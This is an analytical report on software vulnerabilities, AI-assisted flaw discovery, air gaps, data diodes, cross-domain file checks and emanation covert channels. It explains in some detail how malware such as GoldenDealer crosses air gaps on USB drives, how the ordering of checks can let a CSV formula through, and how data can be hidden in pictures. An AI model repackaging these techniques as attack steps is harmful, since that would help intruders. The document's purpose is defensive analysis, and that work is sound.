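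*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, traced the vulnerabilities reported in the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years to the version in which each first appeared. About 62% were already present when the study period began. People reported these old flaws less and less often, which suggests that fewer remained, but the median flaw still went unreported for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD is also a favourable case because its developers take unusual care over security, and the fall in reports could partly mean that fewer people were looking.

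*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examines flaws that attackers keep to themselves, using data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. The exploits and their underlying vulnerabilities lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile.

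At that rate, an attacker with ten independent zero-days has a 44% chance of losing at least one within a year, but almost no chance of losing all ten. Since one may be enough for an attack, ordinary bug-fixing does little to stop such an attacker.

The 5.7% comes from one group, which may have looked for flaws where few others did. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, gives a higher estimate, based on bug reports for browsers and other widely studied software: at least two people independently find 15–20% of vulnerabilities within a year. Even if an attacker with ten zero-days lost 20% of them in a year, they would expect to have eight left.

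The OpenBSD and RAND findings can both be true. Years of fixing can make old code safer if nobody keeps adding flaws to it, while an attacker with private exploits still loses only a few of them each year. Patching helps a lot against criminals, because they mostly use flaws that are already public. It is still necessary against an intelligence agency with a stockpile of private exploits, but it can't be the main defence.

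### Removing a whole class of flaw

In his argument, Schneier made an exception for tools and programming methods that eliminate an entire class of flaws. These can greatly improve security even if flaws are plentiful. The number of flaws matters much less because nobody has to find them one by one.

Memory-safety flaws are the best example. In C and C++, a programming mistake can let a program read or change memory it should not touch, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. Memory-safe languages prevent most such mistakes. Java does this partly by checking the program as it runs, while Rust does much of the checking before the program runs.

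Google writes much of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages and has left most of the old code in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The count fell as well as the share, so the smaller share doesn't only reflect an increase in other flaws. The OpenBSD study suggests that Google didn't have to rewrite everything because old flaws gradually run out as people find them, so long as new code doesn't add more.

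Vander Stoep, who works on Android's security, also claims that Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single potential flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even a factor of 100 would be far larger than most security measures achieve.

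Google's experience with Rust gives little sign that safer programming costs much more, which is the usual objection to it. Google's developers had to undo Rust changes a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Google didn't assign work to the two languages at random, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust don't prevent other kinds of flaw, such as a programmer forgetting to check a password. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, of which about 32, or roughly 35%, were memory-safety problems. Many of the others let an attacker pass off commands as data or get past a login check. Removing the 32 might still stop more than 35% of the attacks, because some attacks on phones need three or more flaws in sequence and fail if one is missing.

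This is the strongest reply to the claim that fixing vulnerabilities barely helps, and it gives buyers something concrete to ask suppliers about. If a supplier says it fixed 200 vulnerabilities last year, its software may now have 200 fewer, or it may just have a lot of them. The supplier can show how much of its code is in a memory-safe language, especially the code that handles data from untrusted sources, and whether the yearly number of memory-safety flaws is falling.

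### AI in finding and fixing flaws

AI makes searching for flaws easier for both attackers and defenders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on cyber tasks of increasing difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that the newest models exceeded the earlier trend. Test environments usually have nobody watching for intruders, so these results are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would succeed against a defended network.

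Other systems can repair flaws as well as find them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested seven teams' systems at the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The systems worked without human help on real software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

AI did not dominate the attacks of 2025. In Verizon's data on AI use, the median attacker had sought AI help with 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work involved techniques with at most one known example, so attackers mostly used AI for familiar techniques. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to human and organisational failures.

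By the first half of 2026, AI was clearly affecting the discovery of software flaws. Garrity found that published CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers targeted about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in comparable periods of the two previous years. They had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws he could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, close to the rate for all flaws.

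Garrity is particularly sceptical about Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, but he could trace only 126 to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited just one. He concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped and has had a real but modest impact so far, though he thinks it is worth watching as the technology matures.

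His numbers support a narrower conclusion. If a maker fixes a flaw before attackers learn of it, its lack of exploitation is a success for defenders. The gap between 23,019 findings and 126 CVEs could mean that most findings were wrong or trivial, or that makers hadn't yet dealt with them. Attackers who use AI to find zero-days don't publish the results, so those flaws would not appear among the 1,061. Attackers can also exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, and more capable models have appeared since his count ended in June.

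Inexpensive searches for flaws could weaken the pessimistic side of the density argument. If attackers and defenders examine the same code with similar models, they should find more of the same flaws, and a secret stockpile would lose its value faster than RAND's 5.7% a year. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before releasing it, but attackers benefit if they can search old products faster than the makers can fix them.

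People are currently the main bottleneck in fixing flaws, because someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write or approve a fix, and test it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI-generated reports have exceeded what human reviewers can handle, and that this is why some schemes that accept reports from outside researchers have closed, including the one for the widely used program cURL. Once a fix is released, customers still have to install it, and Verizon's 43-day median for doing so dates from before most of the increase in CVEs.

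AI-written patches might relieve some of this, but only for products that somebody still maintains. Routers and firewalls often stay in use after their makers stop supporting them, and CISA issued a separate directive about such devices in the first half of 2026. When a model finds a flaw in one, the maker won't release a patch, so the owner has to replace the device, disconnect it or accept the risk.

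## Isolating a system with an air gap

An owner who cannot accept the risk of keeping a computer connected can disconnect it from outside networks. Nobody can email an air-gapped computer or try passwords on it from another country. But someone still has to carry files in and out, and in nearly every publicly documented case of malware crossing a real air gap, it crossed on a USB drive.

### Air gaps and firewalls

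Many networks that their owners call air-gapped are connected to other networks through a firewall, a device or program that decides which traffic may pass. An attacker can get through by changing the firewall's rules, stealing an administrator's password or exploiting a vulnerability in the firewall. An air-gapped network has no route to other networks unless someone creates one by plugging in a cable or bringing in a device.

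One test for an air gap is to suppose that an attacker controls every computer on the less trusted side and every firewall and switch in between. If the attacker can then send data to the sensitive system without anybody touching it, the system has no air gap.

The network in Operation Highland fails this test. The Hacker News (2026) describes how spies whom the security firm Sygnia links to China stayed in an organisation's network for close to a decade, including a part with no direct internet access. According to *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* (Centrum.cz), they sent an ordinary web request to a public web server they had taken over, which forwarded it to an internal server. The internal server then logged in to a machine in the isolated part and ran a script there. The network's own servers connected it to the internet, although Muncaster (2026) calls it air-gapped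 in *AI Autopsy*.

Networks can also be connected without a cable between them. One physical machine often runs several simulated computers, called virtual machines, and whoever controls the software that runs them can reach them all. TechIntelPro's *Sygnia Uncovers Fire Ant* (2025) reports that another group of spies attacked this kind of software to get into isolated networks.

### Setting up the gap and keeping it

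Suppose a water company wants to isolate the computers that run its pumps. It should start by listing every connection, and its engineers should trace the cables themselves, because a network diagram shows the planned connections, which may not match the actual ones. They might find a modem that the pump supplier installed for remote support, a backup server shared with the office and a clock that gets the time from the internet. The company has to remove each of these or provide a separate one inside the isolated network.

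Isolating a system also means dealing with its radios, since laptops, printers and even some industrial sensors contain Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile-phone hardware. Removing this hardware is safer than switching it off in the settings, because malware may be able to switch it on again. Phones also contain radios. Staff need an official's approval to keep a phone in the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most secret material, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*.

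The company then has to control ports and removable media. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* shows how easily a drive picks up malware. A European hospital employee used his own USB drive to share a presentation with a colleague at a conference in Asia. The drive came back infected, and the malware spread through the hospital's computers.

According to ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, the best protection is to remove or disable every USB port. An owner who can't do that can keep ports only on the machines that need them, clean each drive before it goes in, and set the computers not to run programs from removable drives. That last measure doesn't stop a device that looks like a USB drive but presents itself as a keyboard and types commands. It is safer to allow only numbered drives that the company bought, and to use them at a single transfer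 station where someone logs every file.

Maintenance equipment can defeat an air gap. A contractor who services pumps at ten sites may plug the same laptop into the pumps at every site, and that laptop probably also connects to the internet. The company that runs the isolated system should keep its own maintenance laptop inside the air gap and have contractors use it.

Finally, somebody has to keep looking for new links. Trend Micro's *A Look at the Threats to Air-Gapped Systems* distinguishes systems isolated for security from those that are offline only because a connection would be expensive or difficult. Systems that are offline for cost or convenience tend to go online as soon as a connection becomes cheap. An engineer might also connect a system that was isolated for security, in order to check an alarm from home. Repeating the survey, including a search for radio signals, is the only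 way to know that the original list of links is still right.

### Agent.BTZ and Stuxnet

In 2008 someone at a base in the Middle East plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop. The worm on it, known as Agent.BTZ, spread undetected on classified and unclassified systems. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010), then US deputy defense secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on the drive, and he called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

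The malware reached the classified network because someone used a thumb drive to transfer data there from the unclassified network, according to the Pentagon news report *Lynn* (Garamone, 2010). The worm was fairly crude. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn said (Route Fifty, *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon*, 2010). The Pentagon banned USB storage devices and later built defences that also look for intruders inside its networks.

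Lynn's account is the main public source, and he used it to argue for a new military cyber command. SecurityWeek noted at the time that some computer experts found the story hard to believe. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, so his account does not establish how much the attackers got.

Stuxnet, a worm that researchers found in 2010, destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* reports that operatives used a USB drive to get the worm into a Windows computer. A flaw in Windows let the worm run without anyone launching it. Many people believe the United States and Israel were behind the attack.

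The two attacks call for different precautions. A spy has to get data out of the isolated network, so an owner who never lets a drive leave can defeat an attack that relies on drives, even after the malware is in. That would not have saved the centrifuges, because Stuxnet's makers designed it for one particular industrial control system and it carried the instructions it needed to damage them. An owner who fears sabotage therefore has to concentrate on what enters the network.

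### Seventeen espionage toolkits

The best survey of such attacks, by ESET (2021), compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks for air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. ESET included only those that provided a hidden, offline way to pass data between an isolated computer and the attacker, in one direction or both.

All 17 malware frameworks that ESET studied attacked Windows and used USB drives to cross the air gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. ESET found no confirmed attack that crossed an air gap through a covert channel, such as heat or sound, although researchers have demonstrated many such channels.

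Most of the frameworks let attackers work remotely by infecting an internet-connected computer and waiting for someone to plug a drive into it. A few appear to have relied on a person on site. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers had to decide in advance which files to steal.

ESET sorts the ways the malware first ran on an isolated computer into three groups, and different controls stop each of them:

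| How the malware starts | What helps most |
|---|---|
| Automatically, through a flaw in Windows | Installing patches; disabling USB ports |
| A user opens a disguised file | Blocking programs on removable drives |
| Someone on site runs it deliberately | Limiting who can touch the machine |

ESET's selection criteria partly explain why all 17 frameworks were for espionage. Its definition would exclude a program that crosses the air gap on a drive, damages a machine and sends no information back. Stuxnet qualified because, as SecurityWeek notes, it also collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected.

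The count of known frameworks is certainly too low, because ESET finds much new malware through reports from its products on customers' computers, and air-gapped computers don't send any. One framework, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. ESET knows of three others only from leaked documents and has never had a copy to examine. The absence of Linux malware from the list is only weak evidence that Linux is safer. The Operation Highland spies hid in Linux's login software, where their earliest traces date from 2016.

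The record also leaves out cases where an air gap worked. If a spy agency looked at an isolated network and chose an easier target, researchers would never hear of it. Nobody has a reliable count of air-gapped networks either. For both reasons, seventeen frameworks in 15 years can't be converted into a failure rate.

### GoldenJackal

In 2024 ESET described a spying group called GoldenJackal, which had attacked a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021. One of the group's tools, GoldenDealer, worked in roughly this way:

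1. Malware on an internet-connected PC copied itself and GoldenDealer onto any USB drive that someone plugged in.
2. Someone took the drive to an air-gapped PC and opened what looked like a folder. It was really a program, which installed GoldenDealer.
3. GoldenDealer saved a description of the isolated PC in a hidden folder on the drive.
4. When the drive returned to the connected PC, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers, whose server replied with more programs.
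5. The next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated PC, GoldenDealer ran those programs. This time nobody had to open anything.

GoldenDealer marked drives so it could identify any that had been in both a connected PC and an isolated one. Windows drives contain the word "BOOTMGR" in the part that a computer reads when it starts. GoldenDealer changed the first O to a zero when the drive was in a connected PC, and the second when it was in an isolated one.

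ESET had GoldenDealer's code, which contains separate instructions for connected and isolated computers, so there is little doubt about the tool's purpose. The first two steps are partly inference. ESET never saw the program that infected the drives, so it reconstructed how that program worked from a similar worm the group used later. ESET also didn't find the program that must have copied stolen files from the isolated PC to the drive, or learn how the attackers first got in.

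From May 2022 to March 2024, GoldenJackal repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a new set of tools. The tools had some infected machines collect files and others pass on commands or send data out. ESET thought it unusual for one group to build two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems in five years. ESET could not link GoldenJackal to a particular country.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

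Attackers are still building tools to cross air gaps. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One of its programs hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so opening a familiar document starts the malware. Another uses a fake recycle bin on the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. Park does not name any air-gapped network that the tools reached.

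There is less evidence that SnakeDisk, a USB worm from August 2025, was meant to reach air-gapped systems. IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui* suggests that its makers, a group aligned with China, may have wanted to reach those of the Thai government. But the worm, as IBM describes it, runs only if the computer's public internet address is in Thailand, and an isolated computer has no such address. It might be the first stage of an attack on isolated computers, or just a worm for spying on Thailand.

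### What isolation costs

Updates arrive late on an isolated system because a technician has to download each one on another computer, check the maker's digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the file, test it on a spare machine and carry it in. If the owner does this once a quarter, an update waits about 45 days on average before the technician downloads it. The median time for the whole repair is about as long in Verizon's data, which come mostly from connected systems.

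Patching a bug that only a stranger on the internet could exploit can wait longer on an isolated machine, though not forever, because malware that arrives on a drive might use the same bug to spread to other machines inside the gap. Bugs in the software that reads drives and opens files should be fixed first. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in Windows shortcut files in the decade before ESET's study, or about one a year, so a machine that is updated once a year will often have had one open for months. But every update also has to be carried across the gap, so bringing in every minor fix may add more risk than the fixes remove.

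Write-once discs reduce the risk of these trips. A disc that goes in and stays there can't carry stolen files back out, so it prevents the exchange that GoldenDealer relied on. A data diode is a device that similarly limits a network link to one direction.

Isolation also makes it harder to clean up after an attack. In Operation Highland, investigators could not download clean copies of the login software to machines without internet access. A faulty replacement could have locked the administrators out, so the team built a replica of the network and tested each repair there first.

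An air gap also slows ordinary work, and staff find ways around the rules. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* quotes a man named Henkel, who recalls that air force personnel used the same drives on classified and unclassified systems. In Afghanistan, some of the drives came from shops in Kabul, because buying locally was easier than bringing in American equipment. He says he warned senior officers and nobody listened. This is one man's recollection, but the behaviour is unsurprising if the approved way of moving a file is much slower than using a drive from the market. A fast, convenient transfer station may improve security more than further warnings would.

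An air gap can also make its owners careless. Lynn said that before 2008, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated." India's air force chief, Ashutosh Dixit, has said of his country's defence networks, "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that," though he added that adversaries turn to insiders instead and that India has measures against them. But according to ESET's reconstruction, the attack on the embassy in Belarus may have required only that an employee, without any disloyal intent, move a drive between two computers and open a folder.

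### Is the air gap a myth?

Some specialists in industrial security think that air gaps in real plants are a myth. Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's cybersecurity operations centre, told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, assessors had never found a control network separate from the office network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. Eric Byres, an expert on industrial control systems, argued in 2013 that modern plants need a steady flow of outside data, and that if owners cut the network link, the data will arrive on laptops and USB drives, which are harder to supervise.

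McGurk's figures are a strong reason to doubt anyone who claims to have an air gap. But they are old, and they don't show how well a real gap works, since the assessors apparently didn't find one. Byres's objection is harder to answer because it applies to real gaps too, and all 17 frameworks that ESET studied support it.

Defenders of air gaps usually argue that a gap makes an attack take more resources and more likely to be discovered. There is good evidence that it takes more resources. ESET attributes all the frameworks to advanced persistent threats, not to ordinary ransomware gangs like the one that attacked Ireland's health service, and says that breaching an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. The attack is also slow. With GoldenDealer, a drive has to make two round trips before a program chosen for that computer can send anything back. If someone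 carries the drive once a week, that takes at least a week, while on a connected network it might take minutes.

An air gap also makes it hard for attackers to correct their mistakes. ZionSiphon, malware for sabotaging industrial control systems, spreads by USB drive and cannot contact its makers. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found that a bug in its location check stops it from ever activating where it was supposed to. On a connected machine, attackers could have noticed the failure and sent a corrected version.

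I would expect the higher risk of discovery to matter less than the reply suggests.

Passing a drive through a transfer station gives defenders a chance to find the malware, and GoldenDealer's altered letters would have revealed it to anyone who compared the drive with a clean one. But nobody publicly described USBStealer for nine years. Malware is more likely to be discovered only if the owner inspects the drives and the isolated computers, and many owners inspect them less because they trust the air gap.

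A real air gap is therefore a good defence against criminals, who can make money more easily elsewhere. It also slows an intelligence agency that wants a particular network and removes the easiest routes in, but the owner still needs other defences. Plants that depend on a constant flow of data may be better off with a few well-guarded connections. Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, a sponsored paper from the training organisation SANS, describes a shift towards treating isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition". That can be a sensible way to run a plant, but its owner should stop calling the network air-gapped, because that name will lead people to make decisions as if no connection existed.

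### Signs that a claimed gap is not there

An auditor can often disprove a claimed air gap in an afternoon, without special equipment:

- **Recent updates with no delivery.** If the antivirus software updated itself this morning and the last entry in the transfer log is three weeks old, the update came over a network.
- **Live figures in the office.** A manager who can watch the pump pressure change on an office screen has a link to the pumps. It may be a data diode, but the auditor needs to see the device.
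- **Remote support.** A supplier who phones to report a fault before the operators notice it can probably see the system from outside. Support contracts often mention this.
- **Shared accounts and machines.** If a new office password also works on the isolated system, the two share a login server. Shared backups, storage and virtual-machine hosts are links as well.
- **A firewall configuration offered as proof.** An air gap has no rules to print out.
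- **Unexplained drives.** Windows keeps a record of USB devices that people have plugged in. The auditor can compare it with the register of approved drives, and ask about any that are missing from the register.
- **No transfers at all.** A system that nobody ever updates, and that produces nothing anyone needs, might have an empty log. If last week's reports came from the system and the log is empty, staff are moving files by a route that the log doesn't cover.

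## Controlling data and emissions that cross the gap

An isolated system that does useful work needs data from outside and has to send results back. People can carry files across on discs, but a plant that reports its pump pressure every second needs a data link. The owner can limit that link to one direction and check everything that passes through it. The owner also has to consider unintended signals, since computers give off radio waves, heat, light and sound.

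### How a data diode works

A data diode makes a link physically one-way. Many diodes use optical fibre, with a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side and nothing that can send light back. Even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends cannot reverse the flow, because that would require different hardware.

Ordinary fibre equipment often won't send unless it detects light from the other end. CybersecTools' *Sphyrna Security NGXS Passive Data Diode* describes a commercial diode with a splitter that supplies the missing signal and an isolator that lets light through forwards and suppresses reflections in the other direction. The source is a product listing, so it explains the design but isn't evidence that anyone tested it.

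Ordinary file-transfer software stalls when it sends data through a diode, because the diode blocks replies. On most networks, the receiving computer confirms each packet (a small piece of a message), and the sender resends any packet that isn't confirmed. Owners therefore put a helper computer on each side of the diode. The sending-side helper confirms the packets itself and sends the data through the diode, and the receiving-side helper reassembles the file.

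Neither helper can request a lost packet again, so the sender has to allow for losses in advance. Suppose the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random, and a file takes 10,000 packets. If the sender transmits the file once, it has a 0.999^10,000 chance of arriving whole, or about 0.005%. Sending everything twice raises the chance to 99% but doubles the traffic. Error correction needs less extra traffic. For every ten packets, the sender can add an eleventh, calculated so that the receiver can rebuild any one that goes missing. This adds only 10% to the traffic, and the file arrives whole about 95% of the time. Codes with more spare packets raise that chance further.

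Losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the receiving computer is busy, so two copies sent minutes apart are safer than two sent back to back. The sender gets no signal when a file fails to arrive. If the sender numbers the files, staff on the receiving side can see that one is missing and phone to ask for another copy.

### Which way the diode points

A diode that points inwards, from the low side to the high side, protects secrecy. Malware can come in with the data, but it can't use the link to send anything out. The diode enforces in hardware the Bell-LaPadula rule against writing data down to a lower security level.

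A diode that points outwards protects integrity because outsiders cannot use it to change anything inside. It enforces the Biba rule that less trustworthy sources must not influence more trustworthy ones. A water company can use one to send pump readings to its office, and nobody in the office can send commands back through it to the pumps. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* recommends the company's own one-way devices to industrial plants for this reason.

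Installing a data diode the wrong way round can remove the protection the owner wanted. A diode that only lets data in could have carried Stuxnet into Natanz, and one that only lets data out would give a spy a fast way to send out stolen files.

Organisations that need to move data in both directions can install two diodes. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) recommends separate flows for import and export, each with hardware that enforces its direction. But if malware controls computers on both networks, it can receive commands through one diode and send files through the other, so the security of the pair depends on what checks the owner applies to the data passing through them.

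A connection that can only start from inside carries data both ways, though people sometimes confuse it with a one-way link. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners, recommends that industrial plants start all connections themselves, so that strangers on the internet have no open port to attack. The replies still travel inwards, so an attacker who takes over the outside server can put an exploit in them.

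An auditor should also check the diode's other connections. According to CybersecTools' *Sphyrna HFD Data Diode*, that model has management ports and can send its logs to either side. These features may be useful, but the owner needs to show that none of them lets data travel in the direction the diode is meant to block.

### Bringing in a document

A diode controls the direction in which data flows but usually doesn't check the content. A cross-domain solution, which is a controlled gateway between networks of different sensitivity, does check it. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, expects such a gateway to block everything by default and pass only data that conforms to a policy.

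Opening a file is dangerous because of parsers, the code that works out the structure of incoming data. The Fedora Project's *Serialization and Deserialization* describes parsers as often the most exposed part of a program, since they handle data before any security check and with little or no action by the user. A PDF reader contains many parsers, for fonts, images, scripts and attachments.

The NCSC's pattern for importing data safely keeps these parsers off the high side. Suppose an engineer wants to bring in a PDF manual:

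1. A computer on the low side opens the PDF and saves each page as a very simple picture, consisting of a width, a height and the colour of every dot.
2. The picture crosses a one-way link. The equipment strips off the network's addressing and control data and creates new data on the far side, so malformed network traffic does not get across.
3. A checker compares the picture with a strict grammar, which is a complete description of what a valid file may contain, and rejects anything that does not fit.
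4. A simple viewer on the high side displays the picture. No PDF reader runs there.

An exploit in the PDF takes over a computer that holds no secrets and that the owner can wipe after each file. The attacker then has to get something harmful past the checker using only a list of colours.

Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a commercial version in which software transforms the files and a configurable chip checks them. The chip's circuits can run the checks without an operating system, which leaves an attacker much less to exploit.

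The American programme, Raise the Bar, comes from the NSA office that sets requirements for gateways to secret government networks. It emphasises independent filters that no file can bypass. CybersecTools' *Sphyrna NGXS UGW-100 Unidirectional Gateway* describes a gateway that is said to meet the programme's guidance and has more than one program for checking XML, a common format for structured data. The gateway also requires two administrators with different roles to approve major changes to its settings, so one bribed or careless administrator cannot open it alone.

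Britain's NCSC is phasing out its original import and export patterns, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) argues that a single box between two networks is not enough, and tells designers to assume that attackers have zero-days and can combine several attacks. The new guidance still describes a sequence of steps that build confidence in the data, but applies them to the whole path from the source to the final user.

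### How each step can fail

Simplifying a file removes features that people need, such as searching a document or recalculating a spreadsheet, which they can't do with a picture of a page. Staff will ask for exceptions, and each exception brings a complex parser back to the high side. Some suppliers offer a compromise called content disarm and reconstruction, in which software builds a new PDF from the parts of the original that it accepts. An engineer can then search a manual but needs a PDF reader to open it, so safety depends on the rebuilding software.

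Software updates can't go through this process, because the computer has to run exactly what the maker wrote. The owner depends instead on digital signatures, testing and trust in the maker.

An attacker who controls the converter can also produce a valid picture of a false page. If the manual gives a maximum pressure of 4 bar and the picture shows 40, the file passes every check and the engineer may burst a pipe. Wiping the converter after each file prevents a malicious document from corrupting later ones, but that document can still falsify its own picture.

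A CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the values, is less simple than it looks. Excel treats any value that starts with an equals sign as a formula, which surprises most people who use the format (Intersec, 2018). A grammar for a table of pump readings should therefore accept only digits and a decimal point in each value, rather than any text between two commas.

The order of the steps matters too, as Microsoft's *Data Transformations & Data Security* explains. Suppose a checker rejects values that start with an equals sign, and a later program removes spaces from the start of each value. An attacker can put a space before the equals sign so that the value passes the check, and the later program then turns it into a formula. Every change should come before the check, or the owner should check the file again afterward.

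The grammar can also miss a relationship between two parts of a file. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written for DARPA, Bratus warns that software that overlooks such a relationship can corrupt data or become vulnerable. In the picture format, for example, the number of dots must equal the width times the height. If a checker calculates this with 32-bit numbers, a picture 65,536 dots wide and 65,536 high appears to need zero dots, because the true answer, 2^32, is one more than the largest number that fits. The checker then accepts a file with no dots, and the viewer may read memory it should not touch. Bratus recommends describing the format in a mathematical model and generating the checking code from it automatically, so that a programmer cannot forget a rule that the model includes.

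The checker is itself a program that reads hostile files, and Everfox warns that an attacker could exploit a flaw in it to take control. Raise the Bar addresses this risk with several independent filters. A second filter helps less if it shares the first one's flaws, which can happen if two teams work from the same description of a format and misread the same unclear passage.

### Sending results out

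Unlike import checks, which are meant to detect attacks, export checks are meant to detect secrets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer, should review and authorise data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system.

A human reviewer can't see everything in a file. A document may keep text that its writer deleted, and malware can hide data in a picture. A typical picture stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255. Changing any of these numbers by one makes no visible difference but can carry one hidden bit. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has room for 3 million hidden bits, enough for more than 11,000 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

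The safest exports allow only a small set of possible values, which limits how much data malware can hide in them. If the pump pressure is a whole number from 0 to 999, each reading can carry at most about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Malware that fully controlled the readings could send at most about 10 bits a second if the plant sent one reading a second. To reach that rate, it would have to send false readings, which an operator at the pump might notice.

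### Signals that the equipment gives off

A computer can leak secrets without malware or a network link. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of unintended signals, or emanations, that reveal what equipment is processing.

The NSA's *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a 1972 history since declassified, traces the problem of unintended emissions to the Second World War, when engineers at Bell Laboratories noticed that an instrument across the room reacted whenever an army encryption machine operated. To convince the army of the risk, they recorded signals for about an hour from a building 80 feet from one of its code rooms and recovered about three-quarters of the messages. They did not need to break the code because signals from the machine's electrical parts revealed the original text.

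Spies have used such signals. In his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, wrote that in the early 1960s MI5 found a faint second signal on the cable carrying the French embassy's encrypted messages out of London. He said this signal was the unencrypted text. This is one man's account of a secret operation, but it fits what the Bell engineers had found.

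Bell's engineers proposed three remedies that are still in use. Shielding surrounds the equipment with metal, which blocks radio waves. Filtering removes unwanted signals from power and telephone cables that leave the room. Masking adds noise to hide what remains. A good shielded room can weaken a radio signal by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion, but an open door or one unfiltered cable can undo much of that protection.

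Keeping equipment far from potential listeners often costs less than protecting it heavily. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener 100 metres away receives a hundredth of the power that one 10 metres away would. Zoning applies this to a building: the owner puts the most sensitive equipment in the middle and uses less heavily protected equipment where the fence is far away. NATO's standard defines three levels of equipment, for when the nearest listener is assumed to be about 1, 20 or 100 metres away.

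### Covert channels in the laboratory

Equipment produces emanations during normal operation. In the experiments that follow, malware on the computer deliberately produces a signal to create a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant for communication. The malware must first reach the computer, most likely on a USB drive, and a receiver must be close enough to pick up the signal.

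*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver. A program on a computer played sounds too high for most people to hear, and a program on the watch turned them back into data. The signal travelled more than 6 metres at up to 50 bits a second, and typing on a keyboard hardly disturbed it. A real attacker would have to infect both the computer and the watch of someone who works near it. The wearer's body can also block the sound.

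The experiment shows that a watch can receive such signals, but it gives only a rough idea of their range and reliability. A laptop's own speakers sent 5 bits a second without errors at every distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits a second, the message failed completely at 8 metres but arrived perfectly at 9, which Guri suggests may be due to reflections. All the error rates he reports for separate speakers and for the laptop are multiples of about one in 24, which suggests that each test message had only 24 bits or so. A channel that got one bit in ten wrong would still deliver 24 bits perfectly about 8% of the time.

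In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) sent data by switching USB devices on and off. A phone charging from the computer could receive 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second through changes in its charging state. An observer could read 1 bit a second from a mouse whose light went out whenever the computer disabled it. The malware needed administrator rights, and the results depended heavily on the equipment. Of the five accessories the team tried, three worked with its Windows laptop and none worked with its Ubuntu desktop.

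The team also received the signal by radio, but only with an antenna touching the USB cable. Every bit was correct in the two examples they show, which were 6 and 48 bits long. They did not measure an error rate for any version.

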